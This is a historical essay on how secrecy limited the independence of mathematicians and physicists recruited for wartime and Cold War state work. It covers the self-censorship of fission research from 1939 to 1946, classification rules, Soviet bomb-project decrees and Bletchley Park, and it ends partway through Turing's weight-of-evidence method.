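# What happened to research independence when states recruited elite mathematicians

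## What research independence means and how secrecy restricts it

Research independence is a researcher's freedom to choose questions, publish results, object to uses of the work and report hazards. University scientists usually have most of this freedom. Secret government work restricts it, to a degree that has varied considerably between projects. From 1939 on, several governments recruited leading mathematicians and physicists for such work, first to break enemy ciphers and build atomic bombs, and after the war to staff permanent weapons laboratories and code-breaking agencies. Safety researchers at AI companies, who study how AI systems might cause harm, now work under commercial secrecy, so the older cases are relevant to them too.

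| Case | Dates | Employer | Work | Mathematicians | Legal means of secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park | 1939–1945 | Britain's Government Code and Cypher School | Breaking German and other Axis ciphers | Alan Turing, Gordon Welchman, Max Newman | Official Secrets Acts |
| Manhattan Project, including Los Alamos | 1942–1946 | US Army; the University of California ran Los Alamos | Designing and building the atomic bomb | John von Neumann, Stanislaw Ulam | Espionage Act of 1917 and Army security rules |
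| Soviet closed cities, including Arzamas-16 | 1946 on | First Main Directorate of the Soviet government, later a ministry | Atomic and hydrogen bombs | Nikolai Bogolyubov on site; Andrei Tikhonov and Israel Gelfand in Moscow | State secrets decree and edict of June 1947 |
| National Security Agency (NSA) | 1952 on | US Department of Defense | Making and breaking codes | Solomon Kullback, Abraham Sinkov | Espionage laws, classification orders, prepublication review |

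Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the American atomic bomb, and its Soviet counterpart, Arzamas-16, recruited more physicists than mathematicians. The Nuclear Museum's *The Human Computers of Los Alamos* (2017) recounts that two theoretical physicists, Stanley Frankel and Eldred Nelson, organized even the group of "human computers" who did the arithmetic at Los Alamos.

A few mathematicians still mattered a great deal. According to the Nuclear Museum, von Neumann began work at Los Alamos in September 1943 and that same year asked Ulam, a Polish émigré at the University of Wisconsin, to join the project. Von Neumann worked on implosion, the use of explosives to squeeze the bomb's core until it can sustain a chain reaction. Los Alamos National Laboratory credits him with overseeing calculations and helping to design the explosive lenses that shaped the blast.

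Several leading Soviet mathematicians worked outside Arzamas-16, a closed city (a town built around secret work, left off maps and open only to people with permits). Bogatov and Bogatova (2022), in *About the contribution of the first magnitude mathematicians*, describe how Tikhonov's group at the Geophysical Institute calculated the course of an atomic explosion directly from the equations of gas dynamics and later did the same for a hydrogen bomb. According to Chernyshev (2025), Gelfand's group in Moscow helped calculate the energy release of the first Soviet thermonuclear device, while Bogolyubov moved to Arzamas-16 in 1950 with the physicist Igor Tamm's group. Chernyshev works at the laboratory's present-day successor and reviews the project's history in a celebratory tone.

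Chernyshev also mentions a government decree of December 29, 1951, that required three physicists and two of the country's best mathematicians, Mstislav Keldysh and Andrei Kolmogorov, to concentrate on the hydrogen bomb. Few employers in the other cases used a decree, but they too largely decided which questions mathematicians worked on. The cases differ more in what happened to the other freedoms.

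### The norms that secrecy conflicts with

In *The Normative Structure of Science*, the sociologist Robert Merton (1942) gave the classic account of four norms that scientists expect one another to follow. Universalism means judging a claim by impersonal criteria, whoever makes it. "Communism", in Merton's nonpolitical sense, means that findings belong to the whole community. Disinterestedness means that the profession's rules reward honest work, whatever a scientist's private motives. Organized skepticism means suspending judgment and testing every belief against evidence and logic, including beliefs that other institutions would prefer to leave unquestioned.

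Secrecy conflicts most directly with the norm of sharing results, and Merton called it "the antithesis of this norm". He argued that scientists have no right to control their discoveries, only a claim to recognition for them, and that recognition depends on publication. A scientist who cannot publish therefore misses the only reward the profession gives. Merton's example of a scientist who withheld results was Henry Cavendish, the eighteenth-century English chemist and physicist. Admirers respected Cavendish's talent but thought his silence selfish, although he had nothing to gain by it.

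The damage to organized skepticism is less obvious and probably matters more for hazards. Merton doubted that scientists were more honest than other people, and he credited the low rate of fraud to rival experts' ability to check the work. By the same argument, a project that shuts out most rival experts loses much of its protection against error as well as fraud. The historian of science Peter Galison thinks in *Removing Knowledge* (2004) that this has happened repeatedly. His examples include the American nuclear-powered airplane and the X-ray laser, which he believes rested on bad assumptions that open international review would have exposed, saving billions of dollars. That is plausible, though nobody can rerun those programs in the open, and open programs waste money too. Secret projects also have reviewers. Chernyshev reports that the Soviet bomb project made mutual expert review mandatory,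 but secrecy shrinks the pool of critics to people whom the project has already hired.

Security vetting of recruits conflicts with Merton's norm of universalism. He argued that closing scientific careers to anyone for reasons other than incompetence holds back knowledge. Vetting deliberately excludes people for other reasons, because officials judge loyalty and associations as well as ability.

Merton was describing ideals, which scientists did not always follow even before governments recruited them. Later critics argued that working scientists also follow opposing "counternorms". Merton himself pointed to patents, which treat knowledge as private property, and to the 93 German scientists and scholars who signed a nationalist manifesto in 1914. In wartime, he wrote, a man of science may be "converted into a man of war". The norms are more useful for judging what recruits gave up than as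 a description of life before recruitment.

### The basic tools of secrecy

When a government classifies information, it formally designates it as secret, with legal penalties for disclosing it. Galison gives an example from 1950, when an American physicist could say publicly that a neutron striking uranium-233 might release a gamma ray, but not how likely this was.

*Executive Order 13526* (Obama, 2009) sets out the modern US rules for classifying information. An authorized official may classify information if its disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage national security and the official can identify or describe the damage. "Confidential" covers damage, "Secret" serious damage and "Top Secret" exceptionally grave damage. The information must also be owned by the government, produced by or for it, or under its control, so a theorem that a professor proves without government involvement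 normally falls outside the order. Other US laws can still restrict private work, chiefly through the "born secret" doctrine, which covers some nuclear information from the moment it exists, and secrecy orders, which forbid inventors to disclose what is in their patent applications.

Few people make the original decision to classify information. Galison counts 4,132 officials who had the power to do so in 2001, and they used it about 260,000 times. Other employees made almost 33 million derivative classifications that year, roughly 126 for every original one. In a derivative classification, a new document takes on the secrecy of the material it draws on. A researcher who thinks a secret is pointless will therefore usually be arguing with someone who did not make the original decision.

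Galison also reports that classification officers distinguish between subjective and objective secrets. A planned troop landing is a subjective secret because someone chose it, and it loses its value once the troops are ashore. A physical constant is an objective secret because any competent team with the right equipment can find it. Most of what mathematicians produce, such as a method for attacking a cipher, seems closer to the second kind. Such a result may need to stay secret for decades, during which an outsider may rediscover it, publish it and take the credit.

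Security clearance is official permission to see classified information. The government can refuse a clearance, which keeps a person out of secret work, or withdraw one, which can end a career in that work without a criminal charge. On Galison's reading of the law, someone without a "Q" clearance who thought up a new hydrogen-bomb mechanism and wrote it down would have no right to keep the page.

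Compartmentalization, or need-to-know, divides secret work so that each person learns only what their own task requires. The economic historian Mark Harrison gives an extreme example in *Secret Leviathan*. In August 1948 the Soviet Interior Ministry refused to confirm the number of labor-camp prisoners and guards to the Finance Ministry, which was drawing up the budget for their upkeep. An earlier paper, Harrison (2017), lists "flying blind" among the harms of Soviet secrecy, meaning that decision-makers were denied the information they needed. Compartmentalization is the most worrying tool of secrecy where hazards are concerned, because a chemist who notices a danger may not know who else handles the material, and the person in charge of the building may not be allowed to know what it is.

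Prepublication review requires an author to submit a manuscript to an authority that may request changes or a delay before publication. For example, a retired NSA mathematician who writes a memoir must send it to the agency before showing it to a publisher. In the Soviet Union, authors in general, not just those with access to secrets, needed approval from Glavlit, the principal censorship agency. *The materiality of secrets* (Siddiqi, 2023) examines Glavlit's paperwork.

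Obama's order bars officials from classifying information to hide lawbreaking, inefficiency or error, or to prevent embarrassment. It also bars them from classifying basic research that has no clear relation to national security. Employees who think a classification is improper are "encouraged and expected" to challenge it, without retribution, and can appeal to a panel drawn from several agencies. But this right does not cover documents that an author must submit for prepublication review, and the order gives nobody a right to enforce it in court, so its protections depend on how willing the executive branch is to correct itself.

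Soviet law left researchers far less room. The Council of Ministers of the USSR's *List of Information Comprising State Secrets* (1947) ended with a clause covering any other information the Council might declare secret. The Presidium of the Supreme Soviet's *Responsibility for Disclosure of State Secrets* (1947) punished disclosure with eight to twelve years in a labor camp. In a dispatch later published by the State Department, American diplomats in Moscow judged the code far more severe than what most civilized countries imposed in wartime. The diplomats were hardly neutral, but the breadth of the list and the length of the sentences support their judgment. The embassy also reported that the decrees appeared to end the prospect of exchanging scientists.

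Companies use the same methods to protect secrets. Arvin Quist, who wrote a long study of classification for the US Department of Energy, could find no principles underlying the American system, so he looked for some in trade secret law. In Galison's account, Quist noted that companies also limit knowledge to those who need it, and that a former employee may take away general skills but not the employer's special confidential knowledge. The main differences are that companies protect profits rather than national security and rely mostly on contracts and lawsuits.

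### Three questions to ask of each case

Secrecy often limits publication without stopping it entirely. A paper may come out ten years late or without its most important number, and a researcher may be free to publish on any subject except the one they know best.

Dissent here means objecting to the purpose of the work or to how others will use it. It requires some knowledge of that purpose, which compartmentalization can keep from the people doing the work. For example, a person who calculates shock waves without learning what the calculations are for has nothing definite to object to.

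One question about research independence is whether recruits could report a hazard and whether the report changed anything. The second part matters because an employer can run an excellent channel for warnings and ignore whatever comes through it. A safety concern is a warning that the work or its product may cause unintended harm, such as a fire in a processing plant or radiation sickness among its staff. People who raise safety concerns also want something different from a manager than dissenters do. Someone who wants safer storage for uranium accepts the goal of building a bomb, while someone who opposes dropping the bomb may not. An employer can be generous to the first person and ruthless to the second, although the same scientist may hold both views.

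Managers have reason to welcome complaints about resources and methods, even blunt ones, because a request for more staff, better machines or another technical approach helps them reach their own goal. In November 1948 Sergei Vavilov, who directed the Moscow physics institute where Andrei Sakharov worked, told the bomb project's leaders that Sakharov had found a fundamentally different design for a hydrogen bomb, and insisted that the group drop its assigned design and pursue the new one. This was open disagreement with an official plan under Stalin, and it led to the device that the Soviet Union tested in August 1953. Chernyshev, who tells the story, also describes a special atmosphere of intellectual freedom at Arzamas-16. That may well be accurate for technical argument, but it is no evidence that anyone there could have questioned the bomb itself. Accounts of lively debate inside secret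 laboratories often fail to distinguish between these two kinds of freedom.

### Gaps in the historical record

The evidence on this subject comes mainly from declassified files and memoirs, and both are selective. Galison estimated in 2004 that the US government had released about 1.1 billion of 1.6 billion historically valuable pages that were at least 25 years old. Nuclear files were being declassified much more slowly. By a 1995 estimate, the Department of Energy's reviewers would have needed 9,000 years to get through its 280 million classified pages. Historians can still do good work under these conditions. Alex Wellerstein wrote a history of American nuclear secrecy without a security clearance and, as a review in Science for the People notes, acknowledged the limitations of doing so.

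Siddiqi notes that Soviet archives opened to researchers only in the 1990s, and not completely. A team at the nuclear ministry and its successor compiled the main collection on the Soviet bomb, twelve books published between 1998 and 2010, so the institution under study chose the documents. Access has since narrowed in places. In 2021 Russia's Supreme Court upheld a 1995 decree that classified information about secret police employees involved in Stalin-era repressions, according to Meduza's *Russian Supreme Court upholds presidential decree on classifying NKVD employment records* (2021). The Soviet bomb project answered to Lavrenty Beria, the former head of that police force, so secrecy about police employees makes it harder to trace what became of a warning.

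Memoirs fill some of the gaps, but only survivors could write them. These writers often still had to keep some subjects secret for their former employers, and they knew by then which side of an argument had come to be seen as right. A scientist who had private doubts in 1945 can easily describe them as a firm objection in a book published in 1975.

The most serious gap in the evidence is warnings that left no record, because a colleague talked the worried person out of raising them or a supervisor heard them in a corridor and did nothing. Warnings that someone acted on tend to produce paperwork, so the surviving records make secret projects look more responsive than they were. Disasters have the opposite effect, because investigators search for every memo that managers ignored. The surviving cases can therefore show that a warning got through, or that one failed and why, but they cannot reliably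 show how often either happened.

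## Physicists censor their own papers on nuclear fission, 1939 to 1946

American physicists began withholding nuclear research before their government asked them to. No law required it, and they had no security clearances to lose. They were worried about fission, the splitting of a uranium nucleus by a neutron, which chemists in Berlin had discovered in December 1938.

Each fission releases energy and a few neutrons. If more than one of those neutrons, on average, splits another nucleus, the fissions multiply in a chain reaction. A rival who wanted to know whether this was possible mainly needed to know how many neutrons each fission released, which is about 2.5, and what share of neutrons was lost in the moderator, the material that slows neutrons so that they split uranium more readily. Graphite, a form of carbon, was far easier to obtain than heavy water, the main alternative, but it would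 work only if carbon absorbed very few neutrons. Physicists express absorption as a cross section, the effective target area of a nucleus, and a small cross section for carbon meant that a graphite reactor was feasible. Such a reactor would also produce plutonium, which can fuel a bomb.

### The attempt of 1939

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Nazi Germany, thought of the chain reaction years before anyone knew about fission. Spencer Weart, in *Scientists with a secret* (1976), reconstructs Szilard's campaign for secrecy from letters, cables and interviews. Szilard patented the idea in Britain and persuaded the government to keep the patent secret. In 1935 he suggested to the head of physics at Oxford that nuclear physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only among themselves. Leading British physicists were unimpressed.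 The mechanisms he had in mind would not have worked, and some people suspected that he wanted money from the patent. The historian Alex Wellerstein says in Katja Grace's *Interview with Alex Wellerstein* (2014) that they saw Szilard, perhaps accurately, as something of a crank.

When news of fission reached New York in January 1939, Szilard asked Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep work on it secret. Fermi replied "Nuts!" because he thought a uranium nucleus was unlikely to release enough neutrons for a chain reaction. Szilard recalled that both men wanted to be conservative, but Fermi took this to mean playing down a remote possibility, while Szilard thought they should assume the worst and take precautions.

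On February 2 Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, whose group in Paris was also studying fission. The letter was weak and mostly explained a cable that he might send later. Two days afterward Fermi wrote to Joliot about his own fission experiments without mentioning secrecy. No cable came, so the French assumed that Szilard had dropped the idea of secrecy, and in March they reported in *Nature* that fission releases neutrons.

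The Columbia physicists had meanwhile found the same thing and estimated about two neutrons per fission. They finished their paper on March 15, the day German troops invaded what was left of Czechoslovakia, and sent it to the *Physical Review* the next day. Szilard and another Hungarian refugee, Edward Teller, then pressed Fermi to stop publication. Fermi believed that publishing was basic to scientific morality, but he went along with the majority and asked the journal to wait. Then the French note arrived. Fermi said there was no secret left to keep, but Szilard pointed out that nobody had yet published the number of neutrons. They left the decision to George Pegram, a senior Columbia physicist, who did not decide right away.

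Szilard's friends used the delay to organize support. On March 31 Victor Weisskopf, an Austrian émigré, cabled Paris with a definite plan. Physicists would send papers to journals as usual, to establish who had made a discovery first, but the journals would postpone printing them. Laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange the manuscripts privately. Patrick Blackett and John Cockcroft promised support in Britain. Niels Bohr doubted that a bomb was practical or that secrecy could last, but he agreed too, as did a group at the Carnegie Institution in Washington that had also detected some neutrons. The organizers also brought in John Tate, who edited the *Physical Review* and saw nearly every important American physics paper.

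Joliot answered around April 5 that the proposal was very reasonable but came too late, because the American press had already reported the Carnegie group's work. This was a misunderstanding, since the Carnegie neutrons emerged seconds after fission and revealed little about chain reactions. Szilard explained this and asked again, and Joliot cabled back, "QUESTION STUDIED MY OPINION IS TO PUBLISH NOW". Pegram concluded that secrecy was hopeless, and the Columbia papers went to print. The physicist Henry Smyth's official American history of the bomb, *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes* (1945), attributes Joliot's refusal to a letter that had appeared in the *Physical Review*. Weart's version, which rests on the cables, is more convincing.

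The French team's next paper, published on April 22, reported between three and four neutrons per fission. That was too high, but several governments acted on it within days. *Nuclear Fission* (Badash, Hodes and Tiddens, 1986) describes how the German physicist Georg Joos wrote to the education ministry, which held a conference on uranium on April 29. Two chemists in Hamburg wrote to the War Office about a possible explosive. In London, George Thomson alerted the British government, and by April 26 a minister was asking for all the Belgian uranium Britain could get.

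### How Breit's committee handled a paper

Once the war began in September 1939, scientists in Germany, France and Britain stopped publishing on fission, but Americans continued. Szilard suggested to Lyman Briggs, who ran a new government committee on uranium, paying young physicists extra for staying silent, since those without a reputation had the most to lose. The committee did nothing. In April 1940 an admiral sitting in on a meeting suggested that the physicists censor themselves.

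Some physicists had already started withholding their work. In February Szilard had sent the *Physical Review* a long paper with calculations for a reactor and asked it not to print the paper until further notice. He also persuaded Herbert Anderson, a graduate student, to hold back a doctoral thesis that was already in proof. When Anderson and Fermi found that carbon absorbed very few neutrons, Szilard asked them to keep the figure secret, and Fermi lost his temper. But Fermi complied when Pegram, who had changed his mind since 1939, made the same request.

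In late May Louis Turner of Princeton sent Szilard a paper in which he predicted that neutrons would turn ordinary uranium into a new element that could itself undergo fission. This was plutonium, although Turner did not realize he had described the easiest route to a bomb. Szilard replied that his own paper was secret, implying that an official effort was under way, and Turner agreed to wait. On June 15, however, the *Physical Review* published a report by Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson of the first step in the process Turner had predicted. McMillan and Abelson had not seen its connection to fission. Scientists as far away as Britain protested the publication.

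Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, proposed a censorship committee within the National Research Council, an arm of the National Academy of Sciences. Smyth dates the proposal to April 1940 and Weart to about June. The Princeton mathematician Luther Eisenhart led the resulting Reference Committee, which covered every field of possible military interest. Breit chaired its subcommittee on uranium, whose other members were Briggs, Pegram, Jesse Beams, Harold Urey and Eugene Wigner.

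An editor who was unsure about a paper sent it to Breit, directly or through Eisenhart. Breit usually circulated it to the whole subcommittee, then told the editor whether to print it. The reviewers let harmless papers through and held back others, which only a limited number of researchers could see. Breit told editors that he expected to publish the withheld papers eventually, with their original dates and an acknowledgment of the authors' public spirit. This partly addressed the problem of lost recognition that Merton would describe two years later.

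Within a year, 237 journals were cooperating with the plan, according to the National Academies' *The Academy in World War II*. Cooperation was voluntary, and Smyth congratulated the country's scientists on it. But with so many journals taking part, an author who disagreed with Breit's reviewers would have had few other places to publish.

The physicists who judged the papers had no formal clearance. In a telephone interview (Weart, 1975, *Gregory Breit*), Breit recalled that they were simply people whom others trusted. Szilard had done more than anyone to bring the censorship system about, but Breit recalled that prejudice against him kept him out of the group. Breit also recalled that someone in a high position feared that the physicist Hans Bethe was unreliable. So the system had an informal version of security vetting, even without a government behind it.

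### The plutonium papers wait five years

In January 1941 Glenn Seaborg, McMillan, Joseph Kennedy and Arthur Wahl submitted a letter to the *Physical Review* on what they suspected was element 94, later named plutonium. Seaborg, Wahl and Kennedy confirmed the discovery in a second letter that March. Both letters stayed unpublished until after the war. By then the public had learned of the discovery from Smyth's official history, which discussed plutonium in some detail. The government had released it days after the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

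Ending the arrangement was awkward, as the editor's correspondence quoted in APS News' *How the Discovery Papers on Plutonium Were Finally Published* (2024) shows. On March 5, 1946, Tate sent Edward Condon, president of the American Physical Society, a list of 18 withheld letters and articles and offered to stop publication if Condon thought it unwise. Condon agreed that more delay would only harm research, but he worried about "spy scare hysteria" and wanted Tate to consult Richard Tolman, who had chaired the Manhattan Project's declassification committee.

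Tolman replied that a paper of this kind belonged to its author, and that neither author nor editor had any legal obligation to consult anyone. But he added that publication might conflict with the Espionage Act, and that a prudent editor would ask the officer in charge of declassification. The surviving letters do not show whether Tate asked. Many of the papers, including both plutonium letters, appeared in the April 1946 issue, and Seaborg and McMillan shared the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1951. They received the credit Breit had promised, but a prizewinning discovery is an easy case, and a young physicist with a modest result probably lost more from a five-year wait.

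### Graphite and the German reactor

The best-known argument that the censorship mattered concerns Fermi's unpublished measurement of how readily carbon absorbs neutrons. In January 1941, in Heidelberg, Walther Bothe and Peter Jensen tested graphite from the Siemens company and calculated that carbon itself had an absorption cross section of about 7.5 millibarns, just under the limit of 7.8 that another German physicist had given for a working reactor. Bothe concluded that graphite was unsuitable, and Germany relied on heavy water, of which it never had enough. Fermi's value was 3.0, and Weart thought that publishing it might conceivably have changed the course of the war.

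More recent work makes this less likely. Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024), in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*, recalculated the wartime measurements with modern data and found that the Siemens graphite really was too impure. It contained boron, which strongly absorbs neutrons. Its impurities were equivalent to about 6.6 parts per million of boron, against 1.4 in the best American graphite. Bothe had tried to correct for impurities by burning a sample and testing the ash, but some of the boron escapes during burning.

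German scientists worked this out without Fermi's help. Wilhelm Hanle reported boron in the Siemens graphite in April 1941, three months after Bothe's test. The German army distributed such reports on a need-to-know basis, and Bothe apparently never learned of Hanle's result directly. The army knew about the boron when it reviewed the project in February 1942 but judged purer carbon practically impossible to make. According to Park and colleagues, the Americans succeeded because they found an exceptionally pure petroleum coke in Pennsylvania, while Germany had lost its American supply in January 1940 and needed its coke for steel. They also think Fermi's figure was close to the true value of 3.2 only because of experimental errors. When the experiment was repeated in 1942, it gave 4.9.

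If a value of 3.0 had been published, Bothe would still have known in 1940 that something was wrong with the German graphite. A Siemens manager claimed after the war that the company could have supplied a small amount of purer material that year, so an earlier hint might have helped laboratory work, but it would hardly have produced the hundreds of tons a reactor needed. MIRI's *New report* (2015), which summarizes a study by Grace for an AI safety institute, similarly concludes that Szilard's efforts as a whole probably slowed the German project somewhat, but that this may have mattered little because the project fell far behind for other reasons.

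The secrecy also misled friendly scientists. Weart notes that British physicists, following French colleagues who had escaped to England, also thought carbon was an unlikely choice.

### What Flerov saw in the journals

Georgy Flerov, a young Soviet physicist, had helped discover that uranium nuclei sometimes split without being struck by a neutron. Soviet nuclear research stopped in 1941, when most physicists went into war work. According to the Nuclear Museum, Flerov, who was training as an air force engineer, got permission to give a seminar in Kazan arguing that it should resume. He failed to persuade colleagues or officials. Then he noticed that American journals had stopped printing new papers on nuclear physics, correctly inferred that there was a secret project, and wrote to Stalin in April 1942. It is unclear whether the letter alone made a difference, according to the New York Review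 of Books, which draws on the historian David Holloway for the story. The science news site Scientific Russia reports that the army recalled Flerov from the front in 1943, after intelligence confirmed that the West was working on the problem.

The inference was fairly easy to make. The National Academy had publicly announced the voluntary censorship, and TIME reported that the *Physical Review* had so little to print that it was coming out once a month instead of twice. Breit's committee had no way to hide that American physicists had stopped publishing, even though it could hide what they had found. A country without spies in the project would have learned only that the subject was worth pursuing, but that was useful to know in 1942.

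### The case for publishing

Joliot's refusal looks worse in hindsight than it did at the time. Weart lists several reasons the French team remembered. Joliot believed in the international fellowship of scientists. The team also doubted that everyone would keep to an unprecedented pact that, as far as they knew, only two refugees supported. They feared losing both priority and the money to develop nuclear power, and they expected copies passed around four countries to reach Germany anyway. They thought a bomb was many years away, which was true of the only kind physicists were then considering, one made from tons of natural uranium.

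The worry about losing priority was the weakest of these reasons, because Weisskopf had already suggested a way to protect it in his cable. The doubt about the pact was reasonable, but better organization could have eased it. Weart thinks the French might have taken the plan more seriously if Fermi, Bohr or a leading American had written to them.

It is harder to judge whether secrecy was futile. Newspapers were already speculating about uranium bombs, and at a meeting in Washington that April physicists openly debated whether an experiment could blow up miles of countryside. Such general talk had not prompted ministries to act, but a measured neutron count did. Only the Paris and Columbia groups were then doing the experiment, so a pact might have kept the number from Germany for some months, until a German laboratory measured it. It would also have delayed Thomson's warning in London. That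 delay could have been harmful, since Wellerstein believes that a British report in 1941 was what really pushed the United States toward building a bomb.

Fermi's position had a different weakness in that it depended on estimates of the danger, which were changing fast. Badash and colleagues describe how Rudolf Peierls, a German émigré in Birmingham, hesitated in June 1939 over a paper on the critical mass, the smallest amount of material that can sustain a chain reaction. Peierls published it after deciding that ordinary uranium would probably not explode and that nobody could separate enough of the rare isotope uranium-235. Less than a year later, he and Otto Frisch calculated that a few kilograms of the isotope would be enough for a bomb. Even a careful, well-informed author can misjudge what a paper will make possible. At least for a specific measurement that few laboratories can make,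 this favors Szilard's preference for a delay, since authors can still publish later.

The delay has to end, however, and the physicists lost the power to end it. Wellerstein traces a gradual change between 1939 and 1943, from individuals withholding their own work to review by journals, then to secrecy under civilian officials and finally under the Army. The people who set up the early stages expected them to be temporary, and even military planners thought most of the secrecy would end soon after the war. Szilard, who petitioned in 1945 against using the bomb on Japan, later argued strongly for open publication, as did Teller.

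## Bletchley Park: freedom inside, silence outside, 1939 to 2012

The mathematicians who joined Britain's code-breakers in September 1939 could no longer choose whether to publish their work, as American physicists studying fission still could. They promised to keep quiet about it, and most did so until the 1970s. Inside the organization, however, they had considerable freedom in how they did the work.

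Their employer, the Government Code and Cypher School, was based at Bletchley Park, a country estate in Buckinghamshire. Its best-known target was Enigma, a German cipher machine whose rotating wheels changed the letter substitution at every keystroke. After the war the school became Government Communications Headquarters (GCHQ), Britain's signals intelligence agency.

### Recruitment and freedom inside the huts

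Alastair Denniston, who headed the school, wanted "men of the Professor type", according to Jot101's *Wartime codebreaking*. His colleague Josh Cooper, quoted in Spartacus Educational's *Bletchley Park*, recalled that over dinner at Oxford and Cambridge colleges, Denniston persuaded academics to sign up for a training course. Many of his permanent staff were humanities scholars, but this time he also invited mathematicians, and Enigma especially attracted them.

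Recruits then brought in people they knew. The Cambridge mathematician Gordon Welchman recruited colleagues, students, friends from his undergraduate days and even people from his old school (Shiu 2024, *The Legacy of Bletchley Park on UK Mathematics*). Others came through chess. Jack Good, a young Cambridge mathematician, met Stuart Milner-Barry at a chess match and indiscreetly asked whether he was working on German ciphers (Zabell 2023, *The Secret Life of I. J. Good*). Milner-Barry replied that his address was Room 47, Foreign Office. Hugh Alexander, the best chess player in England, already knew Good and was one of the people who then interviewed him for a job. Personal acquaintance served partly as security vetting, much as it did on Breit's committee.

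Once inside, mathematicians could pick problems and reorganize the work. Alan Turing arrived on September 4, 1939, and took up the German navy's version of Enigma, which nobody was working on because colleagues thought it unbreakable. He later said he chose it because he could "have it all to myself". By December he had worked out the theory of a statistical attack, and the school set up Hut 8 around him the next month. In October 1939, Welchman brought the deputy head, Edward Travis, a plan for a production line running from radio interception to finished intelligence. Welchman's biographer, Joel Greenberg, reports that by November 18 Denniston had instructions to create the new section. It became Hut 6, which broke army and air force Enigma under Welchman.

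Junior recruits had some of the same freedom. Soon after Good joined Hut 8 in May 1941, he proposed rounding the scores in Turing's method to whole numbers, which halved the time the method took. On a night shift he also noticed that letters the German operators were supposed to choose haphazardly were not random, and his discovery became the routine way to identify which of the navy's code tables was in use. Peter Hilton, who arrived at 18, told an interviewer that he was "on an equal footing" with the eminent mathematicians Henry Whitehead and Max Newman.

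This freedom had limits. Edward Simpson, who used similar statistics against a Japanese naval code, recalled that compartmentalization kept him from knowing anything about the work of Turing and Good. But Good wrote that he and Simpson had both learned one of their ideas from Turing, so either some information crossed the barriers or one of the two men misremembered. SIGINT Historian's *The Bletchley Chapter of 'People Against Uncongenial Work'* (2024) recounts that Nigel de Grey, a senior code-breaker, complained in an internal history that some people who benefited from the tolerance of individualism avoided their share of necessary chores.

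*The Hidden History of Bletchley Park* challenges the collegiate picture more directly, arguing that the agency became a highly regimented and fairly typical wartime institution. Most accounts of freedom at Bletchley come from people like the 26 cryptographers employed at the end of the war in Newman's section, which attacked a German teleprinter cipher. The section then also employed 28 engineers and 273 members of the Women's Royal Naval Service, known as Wrens.

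### The letter to Churchill

Winston Churchill visited Bletchley Park on September 6, 1941, according to Freeman (2022). On October 21, Turing, Welchman, Alexander and Milner-Barry wrote to him directly. Their letter, published as *Letter to Winston Churchill (1941)* (Turing, Welchman and colleagues, 2004), began by reminding him of the visit. They had enough bombes, the electromechanical machines that tested possible Enigma settings, but too few people to keep the work moving.

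They described three shortages. In the section that ran punched-card machines for Hut 8, overworked staff had stopped working night shifts, which delayed finding the naval keys by at least twelve hours every day. Another twenty or so untrained women clerks would let the night shifts resume, although the section needed more. Skilled men there and at the company that built the bombes also faced being called up for military service. Hut 6 lacked typists, so since May it had been unable to decode all the traffic it intercepted from the Middle East. About twenty trained typists would solve the problem. Someone had promised in July that Wrens would take over testing the bombes' results, but by late October nothing had happened, and people with other jobs to do were doing it.

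The four men explained that they had done everything they could through normal channels for months and despaired of any early improvement without Churchill's help. They thought part of the trouble was that their section was small, so its needs looked trivial to officials distributing scarce labor across the war effort. They did not know who was responsible for the difficulties. They took care to say that they were not criticizing Travis, who had done his utmost for them, but they offered no such assurance about Denniston.

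Milner-Barry carried the letter to London. He guessed that he was chosen because he was the most expendable. He took a taxi from Euston Station to 10 Downing Street, where a single policeman waved the driver through, and he rang the bell. He did not see Churchill. An aide, Brigadier Harvie-Watt, was puzzled about who he was but promised to deliver the letter and stress its urgency.

The next day Churchill sent his chief military assistant, General Hastings Ismay, a note marked "Action This Day". It read "Make sure they have all they want on extreme priority" and asked for a report when this was done. The National Archives' *A dramatic plea for Churchill's help from Bletchley Park* includes Ismay's reply of November 18. Ismay had contacted the Ministry of Labour and the Admiralty at once. The head of the Secret Intelligence Service had since told him that Bletchley was getting staff very rapidly,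 though it was not yet fully staffed, and that he was satisfied with the measures.

Milner-Barry did not learn of Churchill's note for about forty years. At the time, he and his colleagues noticed only that the obstacles began to disappear almost from that day. The letter caused tension at Bletchley, and the men who wrote it became known as the "wicked uncles", but the worst reaction Milner-Barry recalled from Denniston was a wry remark in a corridor.

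The letter was a triumph of outspoken scientists over bureaucracy, but the four men were asking for modest resources to do work Churchill wanted done. They did not question why Britain was breaking ciphers or what commanders did with the results. The ordinary channels had failed them for months, and the letter succeeded because Churchill had recently visited Bletchley and already valued its intelligence. A code-breaker with an unwelcome objection could not have counted on the same reception.

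### The missing objections

Historians do not seem to have found a Bletchley mathematician who objected during the war to the purpose of the work. That is not surprising if, as Good wrote decades later, the mathematicians felt they were helping to save much of the world, including Germany, from "heinous tyranny". Those in Huts 6 and 8 also knew whose messages they were reading and broadly why, so compartmentalization does not explain the lack of dissent there, though it might elsewhere. The record may be incomplete, since anyone who had doubts could not lawfully write about the work for three decades.

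The clearest cases of dissent come from GCHQ much later. Dennis Mitchell, a senior official, resigned in protest after the government banned trade unions at GCHQ in 1984. Declassified UK reports that he wanted to speak publicly about what he considered the agency's unaccountable power. The cabinet secretary, Robert Armstrong, immediately obtained an order to stop him. Shortly before the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Katharine Gun, a GCHQ translator, revealed an NSA request to the agency. Neither case is strong evidence of opinion in 1941, but Mitchell's treatment shows how little freedom an objector had to speak once the shared enemy was gone.

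### The statistics that Good could not explain

Secrecy hid several mathematical ideas that were useful far beyond code-breaking. Turing needed a way to combine many weak clues about how an Enigma machine was set. For each clue, he compared how probable it was if a theory was true with how probable it was if the theory was false. The weight of evidence is ten times the base-10 logarithm of that ratio:

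$$W = 10\log_{10}\frac{P(\text{evidence} \mid \text{theory true})}{P(\text{evidence} \mid \text{theory false})}$$

The unit is the deciban, named after Banbury, the town where printers made the paper sheets for the attack on naval Enigma. Because logarithms turn multiplication into addition, people could look up the score for each independent clue in a table and add the scores.

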